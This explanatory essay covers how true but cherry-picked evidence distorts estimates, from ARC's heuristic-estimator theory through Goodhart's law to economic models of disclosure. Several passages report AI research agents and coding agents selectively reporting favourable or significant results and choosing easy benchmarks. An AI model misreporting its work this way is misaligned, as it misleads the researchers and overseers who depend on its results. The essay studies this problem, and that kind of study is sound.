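# How selective evidence distorts estimates of what an AI system does

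## How can true evidence give a false estimate?

Selected evidence is true evidence that a person or process reported because of its effect on a conclusion. Choosing evidence this way is commonly called cherry-picking. In work on artificial intelligence, the conclusion is usually an estimate of what a system does, such as how often it answers wrongly, whether a loan model takes the applicant's gender into account, or what some part of a neural network computes. A model can receive more inputs than anyone could test, so people estimate what it does from a subset, which a person or process has to choose. When that choice depends on the results, the estimate can be wrong even though every piece of evidence behind it is correct.

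Some of the clearest work on this problem comes from mathematics. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether the informal reasoning behind a mathematician's best guess could be made as precise as a proof. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and hoped to apply the answer to neural networks, where proofs are usually infeasible. Their terms apply to evidence of any kind.

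### Estimates and arguments

Suppose a model takes a multiple-choice exam of 1,000 questions with four options each. The target quantity is the number someone wants to know, here the share of questions the model gets wrong. An argument is a true, checkable piece of evidence or reasoning about that number, such as the graded answer to one question. An estimator is a rule that takes a target quantity and some arguments and returns a best guess. One simple estimator counts each graded answer as right or wrong and gives each ungraded answer a 75 percent chance of being wrong. Its default estimate, which it returns when given no arguments, is therefore 75 percent. The exam score is only a proxy, or measurable stand-in, if someone really wants to know whether the model understands the subject.

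Estimators also need a policy for when they don't know how two things are related. The presumption of independence is to treat them as unrelated until an argument shows how they are related. Christiano, Neyman and Xu illustrate it with twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random integer x up to a large number N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, so the presumption gives 1/(ln N)² as the chance that x and x + 2 are both prime. This is a heuristic argument, meaning that it supports a best guess without proving it and that later arguments can overturn it. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for x and x + 1, but that estimate is wrong because one of two neighbouring integers is always even, and 2 is the only even prime.

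An estimator of this kind doesn't search for arguments. ARC compares it to a proof checker, which only checks the proof it is given. Whoever supplies the arguments can therefore strongly influence the estimate.

### Twenty digits

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) contains an example that, with a reporter added, shows how true evidence can give a false estimate. The task is to estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without calculating any roots, it is sensible to treat each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. The average is then 4.5, so the default estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90.

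Suppose the estimator is given an argument that the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5, because the square of 10.049875 is less than 101 and the square of 10.049876 is more. Anyone can check this with two multiplications. The estimator replaces one of its twenty 4.5s with a 5 and returns 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. After the estimator has replaced all twenty values with the actual digits, the estimate is 78, the true sum.

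In that version the digits arrive in order. Suppose instead that a reporter has worked out all twenty and chooses which to pass on. The twenty digits, in order, are 5, 4, 1, 9, 0, 0, 0, 4, 6, 8, 3, 5, 5, 8, 5, 9, 3, 0, 2 and 1.

| Digits passed on | Their sum | Filled in for the rest | Estimate | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 20 × 4.5 = 90 | 90 | +12 |
| The first nine, in order | 29 | 11 × 4.5 = 49.5 | 78.5 | +0.5 |
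| The nine that are 5 or more | 60 | 11 × 4.5 = 49.5 | 109.5 | +31.5 |
| The eleven that are below 5 | 18 | 9 × 4.5 = 40.5 | 58.5 | −19.5 |
| All twenty | 78 | 0 | 78 | 0 |

Every report in the table is true. No choice of true digits gives an estimate above 109.5 or below 58.5, so the two one-sided reporters have distorted the estimate as much as they can. The first nine digits come so close to the truth partly by luck. Nine digits drawn at random would give 84.6 on average, which is still closer to the truth than the default.

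The error comes entirely from the digits the report leaves out. The estimator counts the nine reported high digits correctly, but it puts the other eleven at 49.5 when they sum to 18, so its estimate is 31.5 too high. Under the presumption of independence, a high digit for √104 is no reason to expect a low one for √105, so the estimator still assumes 4.5 for each unreported digit. That is reasonable as an assumption about square roots, but it ignores the fact that the reporter looked at the digit for √105 and decided not to mention it.

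### Goodhart's law

The estimate in this example is a proxy for the sum, and the reporter has optimised the proxy. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people or systems optimise it. The familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart originally observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated his remark and Marilyn Strathern made it popular.

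That sentence covers several different things going wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four.

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest form of Goodhart's law. If a proxy equals the goal plus random noise, picking the highest scorer on the proxy also selects for noise that raised the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. If true quality and noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, a candidate who scores three points above average is, on average, only one and a half points above average in true quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often the gap takes extreme values, determines whether over-optimising the measure is merely useless or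 actively harmful.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is too strong for the instrument. In causal Goodhart, someone's action on the system breaks the relationship between the proxy and the goal. For example, a teacher who alters the grades in her own records changes the measure without improving what her students have learned. Manheim and Garrabrant call this sub-case metric manipulation. Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with different goals. The standard example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras.

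Selecting evidence is regressional Goodhart when the person selecting has no stake in the answer but still chooses by results, for instance by running twenty noisy analyses and keeping the one that looks best. It is adversarial Goodhart when a reporter wants someone else to believe a particular number, as with the one-sided reports of digits. The reporter does this by metric manipulation, since withholding a digit changes the estimate while the sum stays at 78. When people fool only themselves this way, it is causal Goodhart, because no second party is involved. Strong selection also adds an extremal effect. After an ordinary report, 4.5 is a fair guess for each remaining digit, but after the report of nine high digits, the remaining digits average about 1.6.

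When a result is picked because it scored highest, part of its score is probably luck, and someone who knows how large the noise is can correct for that with a formula. The correction can fail when an opponent picks the evidence, because an opponent who knows the formula can take it into account when choosing.

### Selection and other errors

Fabrication is the easiest error to tell apart from selection because it involves a false statement. If a reporter gives 9 as the digit for √102, two multiplications show that it is wrong. A selective reporter gives only correct digits, so the same check finds no error.

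Evidence that nobody selected can also mislead, because of sampling noise. The first digit moved the estimate from 90 to 90.5, away from the truth. Christiano, Neyman and Xu make the same point with three unknowns, each either +1 or −1. A proof that one of them is +1 raises the estimate of their sum from 0 to 1, but if the other two are −1, the true sum is −1 and the new estimate is further from it. Sampling noise doesn't consistently push estimates in one direction, and it shrinks as random evidence accumulates. Errors from a lopsided selection rule, the procedure that decides which evidence is included, may not shrink. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of vaccine uptake in India in 2021 with the official count. The survey with about 2,700 respondents was too high by 14 percentage points on average, while the one with about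 25,000, which was not a random sample, was too high by 37. Nobody chose respondents for their answers, so this was not cherry-picking, but it shows that a large amount of true evidence can still give a false estimate.

Test leakage, in which test questions appear in a model's training data, is a fault in the measurement. The score can be accurate and complete and still be a poor guide to how the model handles new questions. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists training on test items and selective reporting as separate ways for a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, to lose its meaning.

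In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two programs that carry out machine-learning research from the first idea to the written paper. Neither trained its models on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 used test results to choose which experiments to report. To test for this, the researchers took sets of five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst on every measure, and reversed only the test results, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A program that ignored test results would have kept choosing as before. The AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate with the best training and validation results in 82 percent of trials before the reversal and 31.5 percent after it. It never picked the candidate with the worst training and validation results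 before the reversal, but did so in 49 percent of trials afterward.

Selection can be deliberate, but it can also come from habit or from an automated search, and the effect on the estimate is the same. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each benchmark, 47 percent of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18 percent when it could not. Nobody had told it to favour easy benchmarks. Agent Laboratory took the first four benchmarks on the list in 82 percent of runs. This is a poor way to choose, but the list was in random order, so the habit favoured neither easy nor hard benchmarks. A selection rule distorts the estimate when it depends on the results or on something correlated with them.

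Even a mild preference for reporting good results can distort the evidence. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives an example with p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this striking if there is no real effect, and by convention a result with a p-value of 5 percent or less counts as significant. Suppose a program computes the p-value p of one analysis, reports that analysis with probability 1 − p, and otherwise reports a different one. If there is no effect, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the program reports the first analysis half the time. Among those reports, the chance that p is at most u is 2u − u². For u = 0.05 that is 9.75 percent, nearly double the 5 percent rate of false alarms expected without selection.

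Gunsilius and colleagues gave four coding agents (language models that write and run their own code) simulated data with no effects in it and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported significant results between 54 and 98 percent of the time. Asking for a compelling finding more or less invites agents to pick favorable results, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. But on real data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its own search and still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. On a different dataset, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the same analysis throughout.

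Bad intentions do not guarantee a large distortion, so motive looks like a poor guide to how far off an estimate is. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes a test in which two coding agents were told to search defensible analyses for the result closest to the hypothesis. The share of estimates that were significant in the hypothesis's favour rose from 18.7 to 26.0 percent for one agent and from 23.4 to 24.7 percent for the other. Both increases were within the margin of error.

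### Why checking each item finds nothing

A reader who doubts a report can check it. For a proof that is enough because, as Christiano, Neyman and Xu point out, a proof brings the reader closer to the truth wherever it came from. An argument that only informs a best guess may not, depending on its source, even if it passes the check.

G(Y | Π) is the estimate of a target quantity Y given a set of arguments Π. Suppose one reporter happened to compute nine roots and found nine high digits, while another computed all twenty and withheld the low ones. Both report the same Π, so G is 109.5 in both cases. Each digit was certain to pass the same check in either case, so passing doesn't help identify which reporter sent it. The error comes from the eleven missing digits, so checking the other nine more carefully can't correct it.

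A reader can do a little better by looking at the report as a whole, and might notice that all nine digits are 5 or more, which would happen only once in 512 times if the digits were random. The reporter can make the pattern less obvious by also including the two 4s, which lowers the estimate by one point, to 108.5.

Luo and colleagues measured how much this matters for research papers. They tested whether a language model could identify selective reporting in 200 projects by the two AI research programs. Half of the projects had reported only their most favourable test results. Using the paper alone, the model classified 53.5 percent of projects correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and detected about a third of the selectively reported ones. With the code and the logs of every run, it classified 70 percent correctly and detected two thirds. A stronger auditor than their 2025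 model might detect more cases from the paper alone, but the runs a paper omits are recorded only in the logs.

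## How far can true arguments push an estimate from the truth?

A true argument can make an estimate worse even when nobody selected it. In the earlier example of three unknowns, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, a proof that one of them is +1 increases the error from 1 to 2 if the other two are both −1, which happens a quarter of the time. On average the argument still helps, because it reduces the mean squared error from 3 to 2.

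A hostile reporter who knows all three values can worsen the estimate 75 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a randomly chosen argument. In six of the eight possible cases, the three values are not all equal, so one of them has the opposite sign to the sum. Reporting only that one moves the estimate away from the truth.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu call the property that fails here "monotonic improvement". It requires that no new argument π increase the estimate's error, so that |G(Y | Π, π) − Y| ≤ |G(Y | Π) − Y| for every π. They left it off their list of properties for a good estimator because they expect even an ideal reasoner to lack it.

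An estimator is safer if it accepts only proofs that the target quantity lies between two numbers. It keeps the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound and returns their midpoint. A hostile reporter can choose which bounds to prove, but the truth always lies inside the interval, and each new proof either narrows the interval or leaves it unchanged. The midpoint can still drift away from the truth for a while, but the largest possible error, half the width of the interval, never grows.

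This estimator makes poor guesses. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. A sensible guess for the product AB is 1/4. The proof-only estimator can use only the fact that AB is between 0 and 1, so it returns 1/2. It also returns 1/2 for A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B). Exactly one of these four products must equal 1, so the four estimates should add up to 1, but they add up to 2. Christiano, Neyman and Xu call this estimator extremely unreasonable. They want one that makes best guesses about what it can't prove, and a selective choice of arguments can distort those guesses.

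### Ten thousand small terms

How far true arguments can push an estimate from the truth depends on how much the terms in the target quantity cancel out. Suppose the target is a sum of N independent terms, each equally likely to be +a or −a. The default estimate is 0, and the standard deviation σ measures how far the true sum typically falls from 0. Variances of independent terms add, so σ² = Na² and σ = a√N.

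If a reporter passes on only the positive terms, of which there are about N/2, the estimate becomes about Na/2. Since a = σ/√N, that equals σ√N/2.

If a sum has 10,000 independent terms, each equally likely to be 0.01 or −0.01, its standard deviation σ is 1. The default estimate of 0 is then within 2 of the true sum about 95 percent of the time. Someone who reported only the positive terms would give a total of about 50. If they reported 5,000 terms at random instead, the typical error would be about 0.7.

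| Number of terms | Size of each | Standard deviation of the sum | Estimate from the positive terms alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | about 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | about 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 | about 500 |

The default estimate is equally good in all three rows. Splitting the same uncertainty into more pieces only gives the reporter more to choose from. Equal pieces are the worst case, because there is less room for selection when a few large pieces dominate the sum.

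A reporter can move the estimate by a full standard deviation by supplying just 100 positive terms, 1 percent of the total. But once the reporter has supplied all 5,000 or so positive terms, someone else has to supply about 4,900 negative ones before the error falls below one standard deviation. By then the estimator has seen 99 percent of the terms and has little left to estimate.

The same arithmetic applies to an average, such as a model's error rate. Suppose a model gets half of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong, and the estimator gives every ungraded answer a 50 percent chance of being wrong. A reporter who submits only the 500 wrong answers raises the estimate to 75 percent. That is 25 percentage points too high, and the error would be the same with a million questions.

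In all these examples, the estimator adds each reported term and leaves its estimates of the others unchanged. Most people, given a set of test results, would instead assume that the unseen cases resemble the seen ones. Christiano, Neyman and Xu call the adding rule deductive and the extrapolating rule inductive. They prefer the deductive rule because they want estimates that reflect why a quantity has the value it does. The rule also limits how far a selective reporter can move the estimate. If the reporter supplies ten of the positive terms, the deductive estimate is 0.1, while an inductive estimator would treat all 10,000 terms as positive and return 100.

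The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, has an example with a far wider gap. Each whole number up to 2³⁰, about a billion, has a value of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average value, which is close to zero. After m evaluations, a sampling estimator divides the total by m, while ARC's kind of estimator divides it by 2³⁰. If a reporter supplies 1,000 numbers that all have the value +1, the sampling estimate is 1 and the other is about one millionth.

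The drawback of this protection is that the deductive rule infers very little from honest samples. If 1,000 randomly chosen terms of an enormous sum all equal 7, most people would conclude that 7 is typical, but a deductive estimator would correct only its estimates of those 1,000 terms.

### Sums that never settle

A finite sum at least comes right in the end, once the estimator has seen nearly all of it. Christiano, Neyman and Xu show that an infinite sum may never do so. Their example is

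X = f(1)/1ˢ + f(2)/2ˢ + f(3)/3ˢ + …

where each f(x) is +1 or −1, the signs are unrelated, and s is a fixed number between 1/2 and 1.

The variance of X is the sum of 1/x²ˢ over all x, which is finite because 2s is greater than 1, so X has a finite value with probability 1. But the sizes of the terms, 1/xˢ, add up to infinity because s is less than 1, and the positive terms make up about half of that. After the estimator has received any finite set of terms, the remaining positive terms and the remaining negative terms each still have an infinite sum, so a reporter can raise or lower the estimate by as much as they like.

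If s is 2/3, the variance is about 3.6 and the standard deviation about 1.9, so X is probably a small number. The positive terms among the first million add up to about 150, and those among the first billion to about 1,500. The reporter can then switch to negative terms until the estimate falls below zero, and later switch back. Another of their examples shows that letting an opponent choose some of the arguments doesn't always help.

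The series has a finite value only because its positive and negative terms cancel, and selection removes the cancellation. If s were 2, the sizes of all the terms would add up to about 1.64, so no choice of terms could push the estimate further than that from zero.

### A proven bound is not enough

A proven bound limits the error of an estimator that respects proofs. If someone proves that X lies between −1 and 1, the estimate has to stay in that range, so it can never be off by more than 2. The estimate can still fail to settle down, as it does for a bounded quantity that Christiano, Neyman and Xu built.

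They start with the running totals of the series with s = 2/3, and clip them, so that any total above 1 counts as 1 and any total below −1 counts as −1. The target quantity is

X = inf over n of sup over N > n of clip( f(1)/1^(2/3) + … + f(N)/N^(2/3) )

X is the highest level that the clipped totals keep returning to, however far along the series one looks. If the series settles on a value, X is that value, clipped. X is defined this way so that it has a value between −1 and 1 for any pattern of signs, which makes the bound provable.

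Suppose a reporter supplies negative terms until they add up to −100. For X to be above −1, the remaining terms would have to add up to more than 99. Their variance is at most 3.6, so the chance of this is below 0.1 percent. The chance is below 1 percent even allowing for every running total. The estimator therefore returns a number very close to −1.

The negative terms among roughly the first 300,000 are enough for this. The positive terms among roughly the first 2.4 million then bring the reported total up to +100, and the estimate moves to nearly +1. Each reversal needs more terms than the one before, but enough terms always remain. If X is really 0.5, the error alternates between about 1.5 and about 0.5 forever. The estimator is more than 99 percent sure of its answer after each reversal.

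### True theorems and shifting beliefs

Abram Demski had earlier proved a similar result about belief in mathematical statements, in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*. He modelled a mathematician whose beliefs are probabilities that a computer could calculate, and who updates them by Bayes' rule whenever someone presents a proof. A troll who presents only true theorems, but chooses which ones, can repeatedly push the probability of many undecided statements as high or as low as they like.

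The simplest version of the proof is mainly due to Scott Garrabrant. To lower the probability of a statement x, the troll looks for a theorem t that the mathematician would consider at most 50 percent likely if x were true. The troll then proves "x implies t", which is correct because t is a theorem. This rules out the cases where x is true and t is false, which made up at least half of x's probability, but none of the cases where x is false, so the odds on x fall by at least half. Ten such theorems turn even odds into odds of less than 1 to 1,000. To raise the probability of x, the troll does the same to "not x".

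A suitable t always exists. If it didn't, the mathematician's own probabilities would give an algorithm for separating provable statements from refutable ones, and logicians have shown that no such algorithm exists. Demski compares the trick to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that a solid ball can be cut into a few pieces and reassembled as two balls of the original size. The paradox follows from the axiom of choice, a standard assumption in set theory, so someone who hears about it may start to doubt the axiom.

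This result doesn't apply to every way of assigning probabilities to mathematics. Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes one, found by Sam Eisenstat, that resists the troll. Eisenstat's mathematician treats each newly revealed truth as a random draw from a fixed distribution μ over all statements, excluding draws that contradict earlier ones by elementary logic. If a statement x is undecided, either x or its negation could be drawn next, so the probability of x stays between μ(x) and 1 − μ(not x). The probabilities also converge to a limit that doesn't depend on the order in which the truths are revealed.

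In practice this protection is weak. A reader commenting on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out that the values of μ must add up to 1, so only finitely many statements can have a floor above any given level. For example, at most 100 statements can have a floor of 1 percent or more. For all the others, the guaranteed range allows a troll to move the mathematician from near-certainty to near-disbelief.

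### An impossible variance

Reporters can also choose which relationships to point out, and this can produce an impossible answer. Christiano, Neyman and Xu give an example with covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, which can't be negative because it is the average squared distance from the mean.

The example has five quantities, y₁ to y₅, each with a variance of 1. Each neighbouring pair has a covariance of 0.9. Computing the covariance of every pair can take too long in a large calculation, so the estimator computes only those that an argument covers. Here the argument covers the neighbouring pairs, and the estimator sets the other covariances to zero under the presumption of independence.

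The target quantity is the variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅. The five variances contribute 5. The terms in each of the four neighbouring pairs have opposite signs, so each pair contributes −2 × 0.9 = −1.8, for a total of −7.2. The estimate is therefore 5 − 7.2 = −2.2.

All the reported covariances are correct, and the error comes from using zero for the unreported ones. The variance of y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃ is 6 − 7.2 plus twice the covariance of y₁ and y₃. Since a variance can't be negative, that covariance must be at least 0.6. Zero therefore contradicts the reported covariances, even though it looks like a neutral guess for an unreported one.

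The maximum-entropy distribution, which assumes as little as possible beyond the known covariances, gives a better guess for the unknown ones. They are 0.9² = 0.81 for quantities two places apart, 0.729 for three places and about 0.656 for four. Filling these in adds 4.86, subtracts 2.92 and adds 1.31, so the estimate rises from −2.2 to about +1.06. The gap grows with the length of the chain. For 100 quantities with alternating signs, setting the unknown covariances to zero gives an estimate of −78.2, while the maximum-entropy estimate is about 5.8.

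A reader who sees a negative variance at least knows that something is wrong. If the neighbouring covariances were 0.5 instead of 0.9, setting the rest to zero would give a variance of 1, and the maximum-entropy guess would give about 2.1. Both are possible values, so nobody would notice the omission by looking at the answer.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu reject the idea of replacing any negative estimate with zero, because it assumes that the unreported terms exactly cancel the reported ones, which discards what the estimator had worked out. The maximum-entropy guess is quick to compute when the known covariances form a chain, as they do here, or a tree. For covariances in general, the estimator can avoid the problem by tracking every pair, but this makes the calculation slower. The same problem arises with interactions among larger groups of variables, for which Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew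 of no fix that avoided an exponential slowdown.

### Which quantities are vulnerable?

Christiano, Neyman and Xu thought that the failures to converge were probably confined to "poorly behaved" quantities. Many of the questions they care about look safer than the infinite series. One example is whether any 256-bit input to SHA-256, a cryptographic function with a 256-bit output, produces all zeros. If the outputs behave like independent random strings, the chance that at least one input does is about 63 percent. Someone could test a billion inputs and report only those that don't produce all zeros, but each one changes the estimate by on the order of 2⁻²⁵⁶, so the total effect is negligible. They note that an argument that changed the estimate by even 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in cryptanalysis.

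Their project depends on most quantities being like this. They want an estimator that, after receiving a good argument, stays close to the right answer even if someone then adds deliberately misleading ones. No estimator of the kind they describe can do that for the infinite series. They write that if a subtler form of cherry-picking caused the same trouble for arbitrary quantities, it would "call into question the entire project of formalizing heuristic arguments".

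Nobody has proved that there is a limit to how far true arguments can push an estimate from the truth. Christiano, Neyman and Xu suspected that estimates would be guaranteed to settle under some condition similar to absolute convergence, which requires the sizes of a series' terms to have a finite sum. They didn't know how to define such a condition for quantities in general, and were disappointed that a proven bound on the quantity wasn't enough.

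Even if they found such a condition, it might not help much in practice. Every finite sum converges absolutely, including the 10,000-term sum for which selection produced an estimate of 50 when the true value was near zero. A real estimate needs to recover after a manageable number of arguments. Christiano, Neyman and Xu suggested that, for true statements, there should always be a rebuttal whose length is limited by the combined length of the statement and the misleading arguments. The 10,000-term sum roughly fits that pattern, since it takes 4,900 negative terms to counter 5,000 positive ones. But a rebuttal that long is little use to someone who turned to estimation because the full calculation took too much computation. Christiano, Neyman and Xu also doubted that allowing for length in this way fully dealt with cherry-picking.

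The problem was still open in 2024, when Christiano, Hilton and colleagues listed cherry-picked arguments among the main obstacles to a good estimator. Suppose an argument computes all the positive terms of a sum and none of the negative ones. They didn't settle whether the estimator should just add up the positive terms or should have to detect the selection.

ARC has since made progress on estimation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that predicts the average output of a simple type of neural network from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. For wide networks, this is more efficient than random sampling. The result is weak evidence about cherry-picking, however, because the networks are untrained and have random weights, so nobody has selected the weights or the evidence about them.

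The Alignment Research Center (ARC) researcher describes a harder goal, an "adversarially robust estimator" of how often a trained model would cause a catastrophe. Such an estimator would need arguments about the structure that training produced in the network. The researcher acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding that structure and using it in an estimate.

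## Does knowing how the evidence was chosen, or hearing the other side, correct the estimate?

So far the estimator has taken every argument at face value, whoever supplied it. A reader who knows the selection rule can make a better estimate. In the example with twenty digits, the true sum was 78, but an advocate who passed on every digit of 5 or more raised the estimate to 109.5. A reader who knows that rule can infer that the other eleven digits lie between 0 and 4 and should average about 2. The nine digits passed on sum to 60, so the estimate becomes 60 + 11 × 2 = 82.

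The remaining error of 4 is ordinary chance. The total of eleven digits from 0 to 4 typically differs from its expected value of 22 by about 4.7. If the advocate had shown nine digits at random, the other eleven could be anything from 0 to 9, and the typical error would be about 9.5. The reader learns more from the selected digits because the selection rule also implies that every hidden digit is 4 or less.

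The correction is weaker when the advocate can show only a few items. Suppose the advocate can show only four digits and picks the highest, which are 9, 9, 8 and 8. Taken at face value, they give an estimate of 34 + 16 × 4.5 = 106. A reader who knows that these are the four highest can rule out any more 9s. Treating the other sixteen as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8 gives 34 + 16 × 4 = 98. An exact calculation gives about 94, because two of the 8s are already accounted for in the report. Even that is 16 too high, because the hidden digits happen to average only 2.75, which the reader can't tell from the report.

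Readers often have to guess how the evidence was chosen. Suppose the reporter is either the advocate, who shows every high digit, or an honest person who shows nine digits at random. The advocate is 82 times as likely as the honest person to report nine high digits. A reader who initially saw a 1 percent chance that the reporter was the advocate would raise it to about 45 percent after seeing such a report, and would estimate the sum at about 97.

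Christiano and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about heuristic arguments. If someone chose an argument because it raised the estimate the most, the reader should also take into account that no stronger argument turned up. The estimators they study make no assumptions about where arguments come from, so they can't make this adjustment.

### When selection adds information

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, worked out when a selected sample is more useful than a random one of the same size. In the simplest case, an evaluator estimates a quantity, such as an exam candidate's ability, and sees only the best of several noisy results. An evaluator who knows how many results there were can correct for the average luck in the best one, so its usefulness depends on how much that luck varies.

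| Number of results to choose from | Standard deviation of the best, normal noise | Standard deviation of the best, exponential noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 1.28 |

With normal noise, extremely high values are so rare that the best of many results falls within a narrow range. Selection then helps the evaluator, who could infer the quantity exactly from the best result in the limit of infinitely many. Exponential noise has a longer upper tail, so the best result varies more as the number of results grows, and selection hurts the evaluator. Gumbel noise falls between the two, and selection makes no difference.

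A small change in the selection rule can determine whether selection helps or hurts the evaluator. With normal noise, the evaluator gains from seeing the best of several results but loses from seeing only results above a fixed cutoff, because those results tend to fall just above it whatever the true quantity is. The advocate with the twenty digits also used a cutoff, but in that case the reader could count how many digits fell below it.

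A 2018 version of *Strategic Sample Selection* makes explicit that the evaluator also has to expect the selection. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes an experiment in which people played researchers and evaluators. The researchers selected samples much as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed significantly from its predictions. The researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample.

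### When silence counts as bad news

The corrected estimate of 82 assumes that the advocate doesn't anticipate the correction. An advocate who knows that the reader will count each missing digit as 2 will show the 3s and 4s as well. The reported digits then add up to 74, and counting the seven missing ones as 2 each brings the estimate to 88. The reader can respond by assuming that missing digits are 2 or less, but then the advocate gains by showing the 2, and so on. This stops only when the reader counts every missing digit as 0. Showing only the nine high digits would then give an estimate of 60, so the advocate does best by showing everything, which gives an estimate of 78.

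Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981, Milgrom's in *Good News and Bad News*. A seller with a good product has a reason to prove its quality, so buyers can assume the worst about a seller who proves nothing. The argument depends on several conditions:

- The reader knows that the advocate has the evidence.
- The reader knows which way the advocate wants to push the estimate.
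- The reader can check whatever the advocate shows.
- Showing evidence costs nothing, and the advocate can show as much as they like.
- The reader actually draws the conclusion that missing evidence is bad.

Unravelling fails when the reader doesn't know how much evidence exists. Suppose there is only one digit, and a 50 percent chance that the advocate was unable to calculate it. The reader can't treat silence as a 0, because the advocate may have nothing to show. The advocate therefore hides any digit from 0 to 3 and shows anything higher. In five out of seven cases of silence, the advocate has no digit to show, and the true digit averages 4.5. In the other two, the advocate is hiding a digit, which averages 1.5. The reader's best guess after silence is therefore about 3.6. If the chance that the advocate couldn't calculate the digit were only 10 percent, the advocate could hide only 0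 and 1, and the best guess would be about 1.9.

These guesses are right on average, but someone who hides a 0 still gets credit for 3.6 in the first case. People outside an AI company are often in the reader's position, because when a safety test is missing from a report, they can't tell whether it went badly or was never run.

An evaluator is sometimes better off without full disclosure. Di Tillio and colleagues found that a researcher who can't commit to holding results back will disclose them all, as Grossman and Milgrom predicted. But when each reported result places a burden on the evaluator and the noise is normally distributed, the evaluator can do better by fixing the sample size and letting the researcher choose the best results.

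### Steering a rational judge

An advocate who has to disclose every result can still choose which test to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and decides how to investigate, but must by law report the outcome honestly.

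Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, and clears the other 40. An incriminating result therefore means a 50 percent chance of guilt, which is just enough to convict. The judge convicts 60 defendants, even though she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

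She decides 70 cases correctly, which is no better than if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation. If an investigation had revealed the truth, she would have decided all 100 correctly and convicted only 30 people.

The judge's estimates are unbiased. She believes the defendant has a 50 percent chance of being guilty in 60 cases and no chance in the other 40, which averages to the correct rate of 30 percent. Bayes' rule guarantees that the average is correct, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit it puts on what the prosecutor can make her believe. The prosecutor gains because the judge's decision changes abruptly at 50 percent. If the punishment rose in direct proportion to the probability of guilt, the choice of investigation wouldn't affect the average punishment.

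Knowing how a company designed its tests keeps estimates of its AI models' error rates correct on average. But when someone uses an estimate to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a model's error rate is low enough for release, the company can still choose tests that put doubtful models just inside the limit.

### Two opposed advocates

A second advocate can supply what the first leaves out. If one shows all the high digits and the other all the low ones, the reader gets the correct sum without knowing either advocate's rule. If each can show only four digits, the reader sees 9, 9, 8, 8 and four 0s, and estimates 34 + 12 × 4.5 = 88, compared with the face-value estimate of 106 from the first advocate alone.

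Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. Competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows both what is relevant and what the parties want, because unravelling can bring out the information. If the decision-maker lacks that knowledge or sophistication, competition isn't generally enough. For example, two companies that sell the same product both have a reason to hide its flaws. But competition can make up for a decision-maker's lack of sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision-maker is trying to serve the parties' interests.

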